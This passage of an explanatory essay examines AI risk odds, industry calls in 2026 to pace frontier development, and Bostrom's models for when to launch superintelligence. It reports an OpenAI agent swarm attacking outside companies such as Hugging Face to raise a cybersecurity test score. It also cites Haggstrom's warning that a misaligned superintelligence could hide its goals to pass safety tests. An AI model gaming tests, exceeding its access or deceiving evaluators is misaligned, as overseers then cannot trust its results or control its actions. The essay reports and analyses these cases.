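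The value of second place also depends on who comes first. An American company that lost to another American company might still operate under the same laws and share most of the winner's aims, so it could lose a fortune without losing everything it values about the future. The argument for taking a large risk of extinction to avoid second place is therefore much weaker between such companies than between hostile states. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the label "prisoner's dilemma" to both companies and countries.

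Governments can make second place less frightening without an agreement with their rivals. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States prioritise avoiding strategic disaster over winning the race. The country would make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. In the two-developer game, defences that raised the value of second place from nothing to 70 percent of the value of first would make mutual caution stable, even if rushing stayed as dangerous as before.

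## What have AI companies said about the gamble, and what have they done?

Leaders of AI companies have described their work as a gamble for more than a decade, and they give the odds of ruin more readily than any other detail. Whether the gamble is reasonable depends on those odds, but also on what would happen if the leaders declined it and how likely they think outcomes between the extremes are.

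### Early odds

At a conference in June 2015, Sam Altman said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. The remark was at least half a joke. In an email to Elon Musk a few weeks earlier, which came out in Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought that if it was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first. The two men helped found OpenAI that December. If Google would have run the same risk of ruin anyway, staying out would have saved nobody, so even terrible odds were no reason not to join in. This argument assumes that their joining would not change the risk, but a new competitor can make everyone hurry.

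In January 2023 Altman told an interviewer that the best case was almost too good to imagine and that the bad case was "lights out for all of us". He was describing the two ends of a range, and most of the probability could still lie between them, so the remark does not show that he held the all-or-nothing view. He said in the same interview that his more immediate worry was accidental misuse.

On Joe Rogan's podcast in February 2025, Musk put the chance of a good outcome at 80 percent and the chance of annihilation at 20 percent, leaving no chance of anything in between. A risk-neutral person with those odds should go ahead if the fallback is worth less than 80 percent as much as success. In March 2023, Musk incorporated the AI company xAI and, later that month, signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Doing both would be consistent with wanting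 a pause but doubting that it would happen, or with wanting rivals to wait while he caught up.

Amodei's 2025 estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" doesn't distinguish among the outcomes in the other 75 percent. Anthropic had given a fuller picture in March 2023 in an essay called *Core Views on AI Safety*, which described three scenarios it was planning for. If alignment is easy, existing techniques are nearly enough, and the main dangers are misuse, automation and shifts in international power. If alignment is moderately hard, catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. If alignment is practically impossible, nobody should build very advanced AI, and Anthropic's job is to gather evidence of this and raise the alarm.

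These cases describe how difficult alignment is, not how good the future will be. Even the easy case could lead to a middling world, since an AI could do exactly what its developers intend while jobs disappear and a few people gain most of the power. The plan also commits Anthropic to finding out which case holds, because the right policy in the easy case is nearly the opposite of the right policy in the hard one. A company that makes its money from advanced models has an obvious motive not to conclude that it is in the hard case.

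### Warnings in the first half of 2026

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) rejected the idea that doom is inevitable. He addressed the argument that AI may learn to seek power everywhere, and eventually take it from humanity, because gaining power helps with nearly all of the many different tasks companies train it on. Amodei replied that this is a vague argument about incentives rather than a proof. He said it assumes that an AI pursues one narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers find that models pick up many humanlike motives from the writing they learn from.

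He accepted a weaker version of the worry: models often behave in unintended ways, some of that behaviour will be persistent and destructive, and more capable models could do more damage with it. He did not think theoretical arguments alone showed that misalignment was even probable. He thought humanity's odds were good if people acted decisively, and that a "hugely better world" lay beyond the danger. But his list of dangers also included terrorism, dictatorship and mass unemployment, so avoiding an AI takeover would not be enough for success.

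In June, Amodei described a future between superb and worthless in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. AI might bring extremely fast growth and extreme inequality, and the economy could get stuck that way. He also wanted the United States to regulate AI much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Independent testers would check the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block any model that failed.

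The comparison with aircraft suits dangers that society can survive. A crash may kill hundreds of people, but investigators can still find the cause and regulators can ground similar planes. Amodei wrote that AI might soon look more like weaponizable nuclear material, "a threat to humanity", and then need stricter rules, but he thought it was too early for them.

That same month, his colleagues Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, and Marina Favaro, who leads its research institute, went further. Quartz reported that they wanted the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development. They feared that AI systems might soon be able to improve themselves recursively without human involvement. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic favoured a pause only if several well-funded frontier companies in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions.

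Anthropic called for a way to slow AI development, but did not offer to slow down alone. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he did not think it was "a genuine call to slow down". Anthropic pointed to arms-control treaties on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model, but did not answer the magazine's questions about its proposal.

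The condition let Anthropic make the promise with little risk of having to stop. If a pause needed five companies, and each had an independent 70 percent chance of agreeing, all five would agree only about 17 percent of the time. But a sincere company could have good reason to set the same condition, because if it stopped alone, it might lose its influence over the technology without making anyone else more careful.

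### The July breach and the employees' statement

OpenAI had a more immediate reason to pause. During a cybersecurity test, a swarm of its AI agents attacked outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to try to raise their score. Axios reported that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. He later said the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities. That suggests a society that can take some damage and recover, unlike the "lights out" outcome.

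In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei, Kaplan of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The group warned of a "real risk" that AI would advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, but gave no odds. The alternative they described was a race in which competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone.

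The signatories wanted governments to have the option of slowing AI development but did not ask anyone to slow down yet, a position that people with very different forecasts could support. Leo Gao of OpenAI, in a personal comment, compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that people must coordinate "to survive". Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, wrote that the effort had to be international and that doing it badly could make things worse. John Schulman of Thinking Machines hoped companies would start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

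### The September call for a slower pace

On September 6, OpenAI published Pachocki's essay *An Alien Mind*. Days later, Jacob Coxon, who had joined Anthropic from OpenAI, resigned and left the industry, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. On September 12, Amodei called for a slowdown.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up its own development across the industry (he cited Pachocki's essay), and the Hugging Face attack showed what misaligned agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and that worse disasters could follow as AI improved. The first of these disasters would be terrible, but most people would survive it.

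Amodei's fallback argument was that if nobody built advanced AI, people would miss its benefits, including cures for diseases like the one that killed his father, and if only careful developers held back, authoritarian governments might build it instead. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could have done little with the time. He compared studying alignment on the models they had then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thought the models were advanced enough to learn from, and that an extra year or two might greatly reduce the danger. Bostrom's case for a short pause also depends on using the time well.

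The plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic promised to do this even if no other company did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Governments would help because some forms of cooperation were legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei said that limiting the rate of progress did not mean halting training, and argued that coordination could provide more time without giving up companies' commercial advantage or America's lead.

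Isaac (2026) reported in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly posted that they agreed on the need for a slower pace. Their agreement could help build the trust that mutual caution requires, but social media posts don't commit anyone to a date or a limit.

### Fixed odds and grim dice

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) objected in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to the idea that AI is a gamble with fixed odds. He wrote that people used to imagine building AI as rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice", but that the risk depends on how developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He thought good choices could make the risks very small.

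This corrects any argument that compares a single p(doom) with a break-even risk. If a developer can launch now at a 25 percent risk or later at 5 percent, showing that launching at 25 percent is better than never launching does not justify launching now. The correction is compatible with the all-or-nothing view, since someone who accepts Dichotomy can also think that careful developers make ruin less likely.

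Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. This repeats the hard case of 2023 and leaves a large gap, because the promise would not apply if a developer thought safe AI was possible but believed its own next model had a 10 or 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.

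### What Anthropic held back

Anthropic had by then begun to restrict itself. The changes that Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, lists include the following:

- Anthropic had planned to start pretraining its next models in November but put this off until January, a delay of six weeks or more, to improve their alignment and protect their weights, the numbers that make up a model, from theft.
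- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers for detecting misuse, which delayed some launches.
- After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on improving future ones.
- It had moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others.

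*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) notes that no security incident prompted the six-week delay, which Amodei announced less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By that measure he is right, since six weeks could be half of a three-month lead.

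Six weeks is short compared with how much Anthropic has accelerated. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an independent analysis found in early November that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. A company that doubled its speed but lost six weeks would still do 92 weeks of work at its old pace in one year. This calculation overstates the loss, because Anthropic postponed one stage of work on its next models and could continue other research.

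The analysis came from METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks and had unusual access to Anthropic's internal information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable aim for a company worried about a race, but a company protecting trade secrets would give the same explanation. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that redactions had affected the evidence, so outsiders had more than Anthropic's word to rely on but too little evidence to check the result themselves.

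Anthropic has also published some figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which tracks how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Such figures would make it harder for a company to announce a slowdown while continuing at full speed, particularly if embedded evaluators confirmed them.

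None of Anthropic's restrictions had the force of law, so the company decided when each began and could decide when it ended. The government had imposed a binding restriction in June, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that the department cited unspecified national security concerns. The order shows that the US government can restrict a frontier model quickly, but it limited who could use the models and did not slow the training of better ones.

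The other companies whose leaders had agreed with Amodei kept competing. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both released new flagship models in November. Constantin notes that the day before Amodei's second essay, Google DeepMind credited Gemini's latest leap to self-improvement. The releases show that agreement in principle had not yet produced a shared limit. They don't prove that either company had rejected pacing, since the companies may have trained the models before September, and Amodei's plan allows progress to continue.

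### A limit based on prediction

Pachocki proposed one on 22 November. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released OpenAI's internal measurements of pretraining loss and argued that rival developers could use the same measure. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next, its loss over N tokens is

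L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N).

This loss is also called log-perplexity, and lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50 percent would have a loss of about 0.69. Pachocki expected new transformative abilities to appear at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70. He wanted developers to agree on limits they would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, for example by finding a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

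At the current pace, there is little time to agree on a limit. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.70 to 0.68 would take about 11 months at the earlier rate and less than seven weeks at the later one, which is only slightly longer than Anthropic's delay. If an agreement took a year to negotiate, models could easily pass the limit before it was set.

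Comparing companies is also difficult. Davidmanheim points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens than OpenAI's. If two models predict a word equally well, each with a total loss of 1.2, the model that treats the word as one token has a loss of 1.2 per token, while the model that splits it in two has a loss of 0.6 per token. Measuring loss per character on the same text would remove this problem.

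A larger problem is that pretraining loss measures only the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool but noted that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, largely because of reinforcement learning.

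A limit on loss would therefore encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Companies could also spend the pause finding better training methods, then advance faster once it ended. Compute limits have a similar weakness. Kaplan wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That number is the threshold for a frontier model in SB 53, a California transparency law that Anthropic supported.

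In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) conclude that a limit on loss would be good but worse than other ways of pacing AI. They worry that companies could cheat, for example by building a very capable model that never used the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly, so its loss could stay above the limit. Outside evaluators might notice this, which is a good reason to combine a numerical limit with Amodei's first step.

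Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures would show competitors where OpenAI stood. He and Kaplan each disclosed information that companies normally keep secret, which is stronger evidence of cooperation than the September posts. Neither disclosure committed its company to stop at any particular loss.

### Marketing, capture and the freedom to slow down

One sceptical explanation for these warnings is that they advertise the product, since only an extremely powerful technology could threaten the world. Another is that the leading company benefits from slowing everyone down. A slowdown that preserves everyone's position harms the leader less than it harms a company trying to catch up. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei about the dangers of commercial competition, but observed that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares and boasting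 of a $30 trillion market. He questioned whether the industry should police itself.

A more specific accusation is regulatory capture, in which a company uses safety rules to keep competitors out. In August, the investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, compares Amodei's proposals to an approval process designed by drug companies and so expensive that makers of cheap generic drugs could not enter the market. Its main objection is to the power to block models that fail safety tests, which could prevent rivals from releasing models for anyone to download.

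Amodei replied that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that disadvantage frontier companies, as Fortune (2026) reported. He thought it was too simple to treat all regulation as either capture or protection for ordinary people, because its effects depend on the details. His June proposal partly supports him, since it would require testing only above a threshold of computing power, which would spare most small companies. But the requirement could restrain Anthropic and still hurt a well-funded rival more if that rival wanted to release its model openly.

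Sacks has also responded to calls for a slowdown by saying that the companies are free to slow down. The AI Daily Brief reported the same complaint about the July statement, along with accusations of virtue signalling and naivety about China. The signatories answer that any company that slows down alone will lose ground to its competitors. This is a problem if second place is worth little, but it does not justify a leader's refusal to slow down at all, because a company with a three-month lead can use some of that time for safety and stay in front. Anthropic's six-week delay in November showed that a company can take some steps without waiting for Washington, as Sacks had said, although the delay was far shorter than the year or two that Amodei hopes for.

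Statements of this kind are weak evidence of what a leader believes. To use invented figures, if sincere leaders would call for collective restraint 90 percent of the time and insincere ones 60 percent of the time, someone who was 50 percent confident that a company's leaders were sincere should become only 60 percent confident after hearing the call. An action that sets the company back can be stronger evidence. If sincere leaders would delay their next model half the time and insincere ones only a tenth of the time, a delay should raise that person's confidence from 50 to 83 percent. Anthropic's delay is probably weaker evidence than that, because protecting model weights also protects the company's most valuable property.

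A leader could be completely sincere and still not hold the all-or-nothing view. Someone who expects either a superb future or extinction would welcome another year of alignment research, and so would someone who mostly fears cyberattacks. They are more likely to disagree about how much priority to give problems that matter only if humanity survives in a mixed world. In June, Amodei proposed wage insurance and retraining for people whose jobs AI threatens, and possibly a universal basic income funded by taxes on the companies responsible. He said Anthropic intended to back its policies on job losses with substantial money. The company would have little reason to do so, apart from good publicity, if its leaders thought a mixed world was impossible or certain to be brief.

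## When should superintelligence be launched, delayed or stopped?

Amodei hopes that pacing will give safety work an extra year or two. Whether that is long enough depends on how quickly the work reduces the danger and what people lose by waiting. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom tries to calculate the best delay for people alive now, leaving out future generations. He doesn't treat the results as policy advice.

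### Forty years or 1,400

Global life expectancy is about 73 years and the median person is a little over 30, so people alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. People would then live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or roughly 1,400. If an immediate launch has a probability p of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

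(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which means p < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

If a successful launch gave people only 60 years instead of 40, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. People would therefore accept near-certain death only if they hoped for an extraordinary success. But even a modest chance of one would still raise the threshold substantially. If one in ten successful launches gave people 1,400 years and the rest gave them 60, the average would be 194 years and the threshold 79 percent.

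The average can also rise when only a few people benefit. One LessWrong commenter doubts that everyone would get the longer life. If only 5 percent of people did and the rest kept their 40 years, the average would be 108 years and the threshold 63 percent. But 95 percent of people would gain nothing from the launch, so by this measure they should accept no risk.

### Waiting for safer technology

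The choice between launching now and never launching leaves out the option of launching later, when it might be safer. Suppose the risk is p₀ today and safety work reduces it at a continuous rate r, so that after t years it is

P(t) = p₀e^(−rt).

If the work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. Meanwhile people die at a rate of m₀ = 1/40 a year, compared with m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful launch. Bostrom's formula for the best date implies launching as soon as the risk falls to

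P* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

With safety progress of 10 percent a year, P* is about 19 percent. At a risk of 50 percent, another year of work would cut the risk by five percentage points. The average person would have a 2.5 percent chance of dying that year and missing a launch with a 50 percent chance of success, a loss of only about 1.2 points, so waiting is better. At a risk of 19 percent, the gain and loss from waiting are both about two points.

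The next table gives some of the delays that Bostrom calculates.

| Yearly safety progress | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
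| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. If the risk is 50 percent and falls by only a hundredth a year, waiting a year gains half a point and loses more than a point. If the risk falls by 90 percent a year, it drops from 50 to 5 percent in the first year, and soon there is little left to remove. The longest delays come in between, when each year of work is worth having but the job takes many years. (At a starting risk of 95 percent and 1 percent progress, the published table gives 14.3 years, but the formula gives about 31.)

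An early launch in this model can still be extremely dangerous. As another commenter points out, if the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the model's best policy is to launch when the risk is still 32 percent.

### Impatience, quality of life and age

Discounting makes a large difference because most of the 1,400 years are far in the future. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the longer life is worth about 33 years of life today, and the ordinary 40 years are worth about 18. The highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching falls from 97 to 44 percent. If the risk is 50 percent and safety improves by 1 percent a year, the best choice changes from launching now to waiting 29 years.

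If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the threshold rises to 72 percent and launching now is again best in that example. But Bostrom shows that even if success were infinitely valuable, people should wait if waiting raises their chance of success fast enough. With the same discount rate and 10 percent safety progress, they should launch now only if the risk is below 34 percent. Someone who expects success to be almost infinitely valuable and the risk to be 50 percent should therefore wait about three and a half years.

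Few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. To allow for this, Bostrom uses estimates from health economics under which twice as many remaining years are worth about 1.7 times as much. If life after the launch is twice as good, and the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, this lengthens the optimal delay from 6.7 to 8.4 years. The risk at launch is then about 21 percent.

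The best launch date also depends on a person's age. With safety progress of 10 percent a year, the formula without discounting implies that someone with five years left to live should want a launch once the risk is below 65 percent, while someone with 60 years left should wait until it is 13 percent. Bostrom argues that sick and poor people also tend to have less to lose, so giving extra weight to the worst-off would favor an earlier launch.

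Bostrom rejects the argument that the interests of the young should count for more because people who reach 70 have already had a full life. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but much weaker evidence of how they would value their thousandth year.

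### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

The calculations so far assume that safety improves at a steady rate and that someone could launch superintelligence today. Bostrom thinks researchers will learn much faster once they have a system ready to launch, because they can test it, adjust it and use it to help with their work. He expects them to run out of easy problems after that.

In one of his scenarios, such a system already exists. The risk falls at an annual rate of 70 percent for the first 3.6 months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for the five years after that and 2 percent from then on. The best pause is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5 percent, 1.3 years if it starts at 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80 percent. Each pause ends exactly when the risk starts to fall more slowly. A risk that starts at 50 percent falls to about 35 percent after 3.6 months and 26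 percent after 1.3 years.

If people can also choose how quickly to build the system, it is often best to build it quickly and then pause. In another scenario, the system would normally take ten years to build, and safety improves by only 5 percent a year during that time. With a starting risk of 50 percent, it is best to build the system immediately, if possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth," comparing it to a ship that crosses open water quickly and takes its time docking.

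This advice depends on the burst of safety progress, whose size Bostrom assumes rather than measures. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that tests on weak systems reveal little about strong ones, there may be no such burst. Hurrying to build the system could also leave the leading developer less time to pause before launch. If it could pause for only 3.6 months instead of 1.3 years, it would launch at a risk of 35 percent instead of 26 percent.

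The best length for a pause also depends on the death rate during it. Waiting would be more dangerous if AI made it easier to build biological weapons or start wars, and much less dangerous if ordinary medicine could slow ageing. In the scenario where the system already exists and the risk starts at 50 percent, a cure for ageing that arrived before the launch would extend the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to 14.9 years with a discount rate of 1.5 percent.

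### Launching when the tests say so

A fixed date makes less sense if nobody knows how dangerous the system is. In the last of Bostrom's models, the starting risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and it fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk.

The average starting risk is 50 percent. A test at the beginning would lower that estimate to about 20 percent if the system passed and raise it to about 80 percent if it failed. Even such crude tests are useful, because people can launch after several passes and keep working after several failures.

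Tests don't always delay the launch or make it safer. In one scenario they delay the average launch from 3.9 years to about 5 and cut the average risk from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In another they bring the launch forward by two years and raise the risk from 15.4 to 16.9 percent, because the time saved is worth more than the extra danger.

An intelligent system might deliberately pass a safety test even if it were unsafe. In *Full speed ahead!*, a criticism of Bostrom and Amodei, the mathematician Haggstrom warns that a misaligned superintelligence could hide both its goals and its intelligence. If the most dangerous systems were also the best at passing, a pass would be weak evidence of safety and might even be evidence of danger.

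### Counting future generations

In 2021 Binder published a simpler model, which Bostrom cites. Its only goal is to maximise the chance that humanity survives until the launch and that the launch then succeeds. Let λ be the yearly risk of extinction from everything except the launch. Waiting is worthwhile as long as it improves the chance of a successful launch by a larger proportion than λ. If safety improves at a steady rate r, people should launch when the risk falls to

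P* = λ/(λ + r).

This is almost the same as Bostrom's formula, because m₁ is small enough to ignore. The main difference is that Bostrom uses the annual chance that a person dies, 2.5 percent, while Binder uses the annual chance that humanity dies out.

Bostrom once defended a far more patient view. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), he argued that someone who wants to maximize total happiness should accept a delay of more than 10 million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. If the future could last a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would use up only 1 percent of it.

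The next table shows what these views imply if the risk is 50 percent today and falls by a tenth each year.

| What matters | Yearly cost of waiting | Launch when risk is | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy of people now alive | 2.5% chance of death | 19% | 9 years |
| Humanity's survival, high background risk | 1% chance of extinction | 9% | 17 years |
| Humanity's survival, low background risk | 0.1% chance of extinction | 0.9% | 38 years |
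| Total value of a billion-year future, no background risk | A billionth of the future | About 1 in 100 million | 170 years |

The last row would be reasonable only if humanity were almost perfectly safe without superintelligence. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk* argues that delay tends to reduce total risk if AI is dangerous compared with other threats to humanity, and tends to increase it otherwise. Delay can increase risk because superintelligence might prevent other disasters, such as those from synthetic biology. Even so, someone who cares about future generations should usually wait much longer than someone who counts only people alive today.

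In Binder's model, humanity either goes extinct or achieves its full potential, and the time before superintelligence is launched has no value in itself. Under those assumptions, any constant background risk of extinction means that humanity should eventually launch, however dangerous the launch is, because it would otherwise be certain to die out. Someone who values the centuries before the launch for their own sake has a reason to wait longer.

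### A treaty to stop everyone

On their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares offer *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* to illustrate the treaty they want, noting that they are not policymakers or experts in international law. MIRI's *Summary* describes such an agreement, under which governments would monitor any training run that used more than 10²² operations. They would ban any run above 10²⁴, as well as further training of existing models above 10²³. The rules would cover any cluster of computers as powerful as 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

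The ban would do much more than keep AI companies from going beyond their current models, because it would begin at a hundredth of the computing power at which California's SB 53 classes a model as "frontier".

The case for the treaty can rest on the same two outcomes that Bostrom considers. At Yudkowsky's 99.5 percent risk, launching gives people an average of 7 more years of life (0.005 × 1,400), while declining gives them 40. In Bostrom's own table, people should never launch if the risk is 99 percent and there is no safety progress. With progress of 1 percent a year, they should wait 35 years. The dispute is therefore mostly about how likely ruin is and how quickly research can reduce that risk.

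The proposed treaty has no end date, but Bostrom points out that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually. They suggest first using genetic engineering to create people clever enough to manage the transition. On this reading, the treaty would delay superintelligence for a very long time and allow a different kind of safety progress.

The treaty would also secure the fallback, because a country that declines to launch gets its 40 years only if its rivals decline too. That is why Yudkowsky and Soares don't simply ask the most careful developers to stop.

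A person could support stopping without being nearly so pessimistic, if she expects only modest benefits from AI. If she thinks success would extend life only from 40 to 60 years, and that the risk is 40 percent and won't fall, she should prefer never to launch.

### Objections and replies

The most common objection to Bostrom's paper is that it ignores future people. Haggstrom finds this especially striking because Bostrom's earlier work helped found longtermism, the view that we should give great weight to the distant future. Haggstrom suspects that readers will take the paper as a case for rushing, while Bostrom can say he was only exploring one moral view. A LessWrong commenter adds that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled humanity's survival on a tiny chance of immortality.

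Bostrom replied on LessWrong that he does not consider this moral view correct on its own, but that it may be part of a better one. He also argued that governments act more as if they want to help their current citizens than as if they care equally about everyone who might ever live. That is probably true, but a government can care less about future people and still care whether there are any.

Even a small concern for later generations would justify a much longer delay. Suppose, as another commenter proposed, that people alive today would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, they could wait almost 20 years instead of nine, and the risk at launch would be about 6 percent instead of 19.

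Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks a launch should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population, though not of everyone. He doubts it would get that support, because most people would find it absurd to risk being killed by AI in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. In response to a similar complaint on LessWrong, Bostrom said that his calculations can inform the decision whoever ought to make it, just as a patient can use an analysis of the risks before agreeing to surgery. This is a fair defence of doing the analysis, but it doesn't settle whether anyone has the right to launch superintelligence.

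One commenter tests the 97 percent figure by imagining a technology that would certainly kill 97 percent of people and let the rest live for 1,400 years. Most people would be horrified by such a technology, but the go-or-no-go calculation gives the same result for it as for a 97 percent chance that everyone dies. That gamble is arguably worse, since the commenter's technology would leave survivors who could rebuild. Bostrom replied that the calculation shows only what would raise life expectancy, not what is acceptable. He added that killing people in a lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, and that some people object to such unequal results. These replies are reasonable, but they also mean that nobody can decide whether to launch from the 97 percent figure alone.

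Other commenters object that the model has almost no outcomes between death and a long, healthy life, and none worse than death. For example, the people who control AI might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If a launch had a 5 percent chance of giving everyone 1,400 years as bad as ordinary years are good, the highest acceptable risk of extinction would fall from 97 to 87 percent. If those years were ten times as bad, the limit would fall to 42 percent.

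Bostrom does allow for some outcomes in between. He notes that p(doom) could stand for the expected share of people who die, and that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. He concludes that the acceptable chance of misalignment could be even higher than 97 percent, perhaps 100. But he considers only how long people live and how pleasant their lives are, so a world in which people lived comfortably for 1,400 years and had no say over anything would count as a success.

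### If there is no launch day

Bostrom acknowledges that companies may release slightly better systems every few months while the economy comes to depend on them, so that nobody ever "launches" superintelligence on a particular day. He still expects the main lessons of his models to apply.

Even if AI progress is gradual, with each new system bringing some benefit and some risk, people can still weigh another year of safety work against a year's delay in the benefits. Gradual progress may also strengthen the case for waiting, because early systems could improve medicine and so give people more time to wait. If these systems doubled the average remaining life from 40 to 80 years, the risk at which people should launch superintelligence would fall from 19 to 10 percent, assuming safety progress of 10 percent a year.

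But a series of small steps can add up to a risk that nobody would have accepted all at once. If each of 20 steps has a 2 percent chance of making the loss of human control irreversible, the total risk is about 33 percent, although no one ever had to approve a risk of more than 2 percent at a time. Someone who weighs each step's risk only against that step's benefits may never notice the total.

Gradual change also makes it harder to time a pause before launch. If people lose influence as Kulveit and colleagues describe, a government may already depend on AI companies for its taxes and on AI systems for its administration by the time a pause seems justified. It may still have the legal power to pause but be unable to do without that revenue or those systems.

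Timing would then mean deciding when to give up particular kinds of control. A ministry that uses AI to draft its budget can return to human drafting if enough staff still know how. Once those staff have all left, that could take years. Careful governments would therefore take reversible steps early, learn from them, and delay the ones that are hard to undo. This resembles Bostrom's testing model, except that a test there shows whether a system is likely to kill everyone, while a slow loss of influence might look like success at every stage.

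### When a pause backfires

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could do harm, even if a perfect one would help. If it comes too early, researchers may learn little and the public may refuse to support a second one. A commenter replies that this might have been true in 2023 but is unlikely in 2026, a view Amodei shares. Development could also move to less careful countries or into secret projects. An exemption for national security could shift work from companies to the military, where there is less public oversight.

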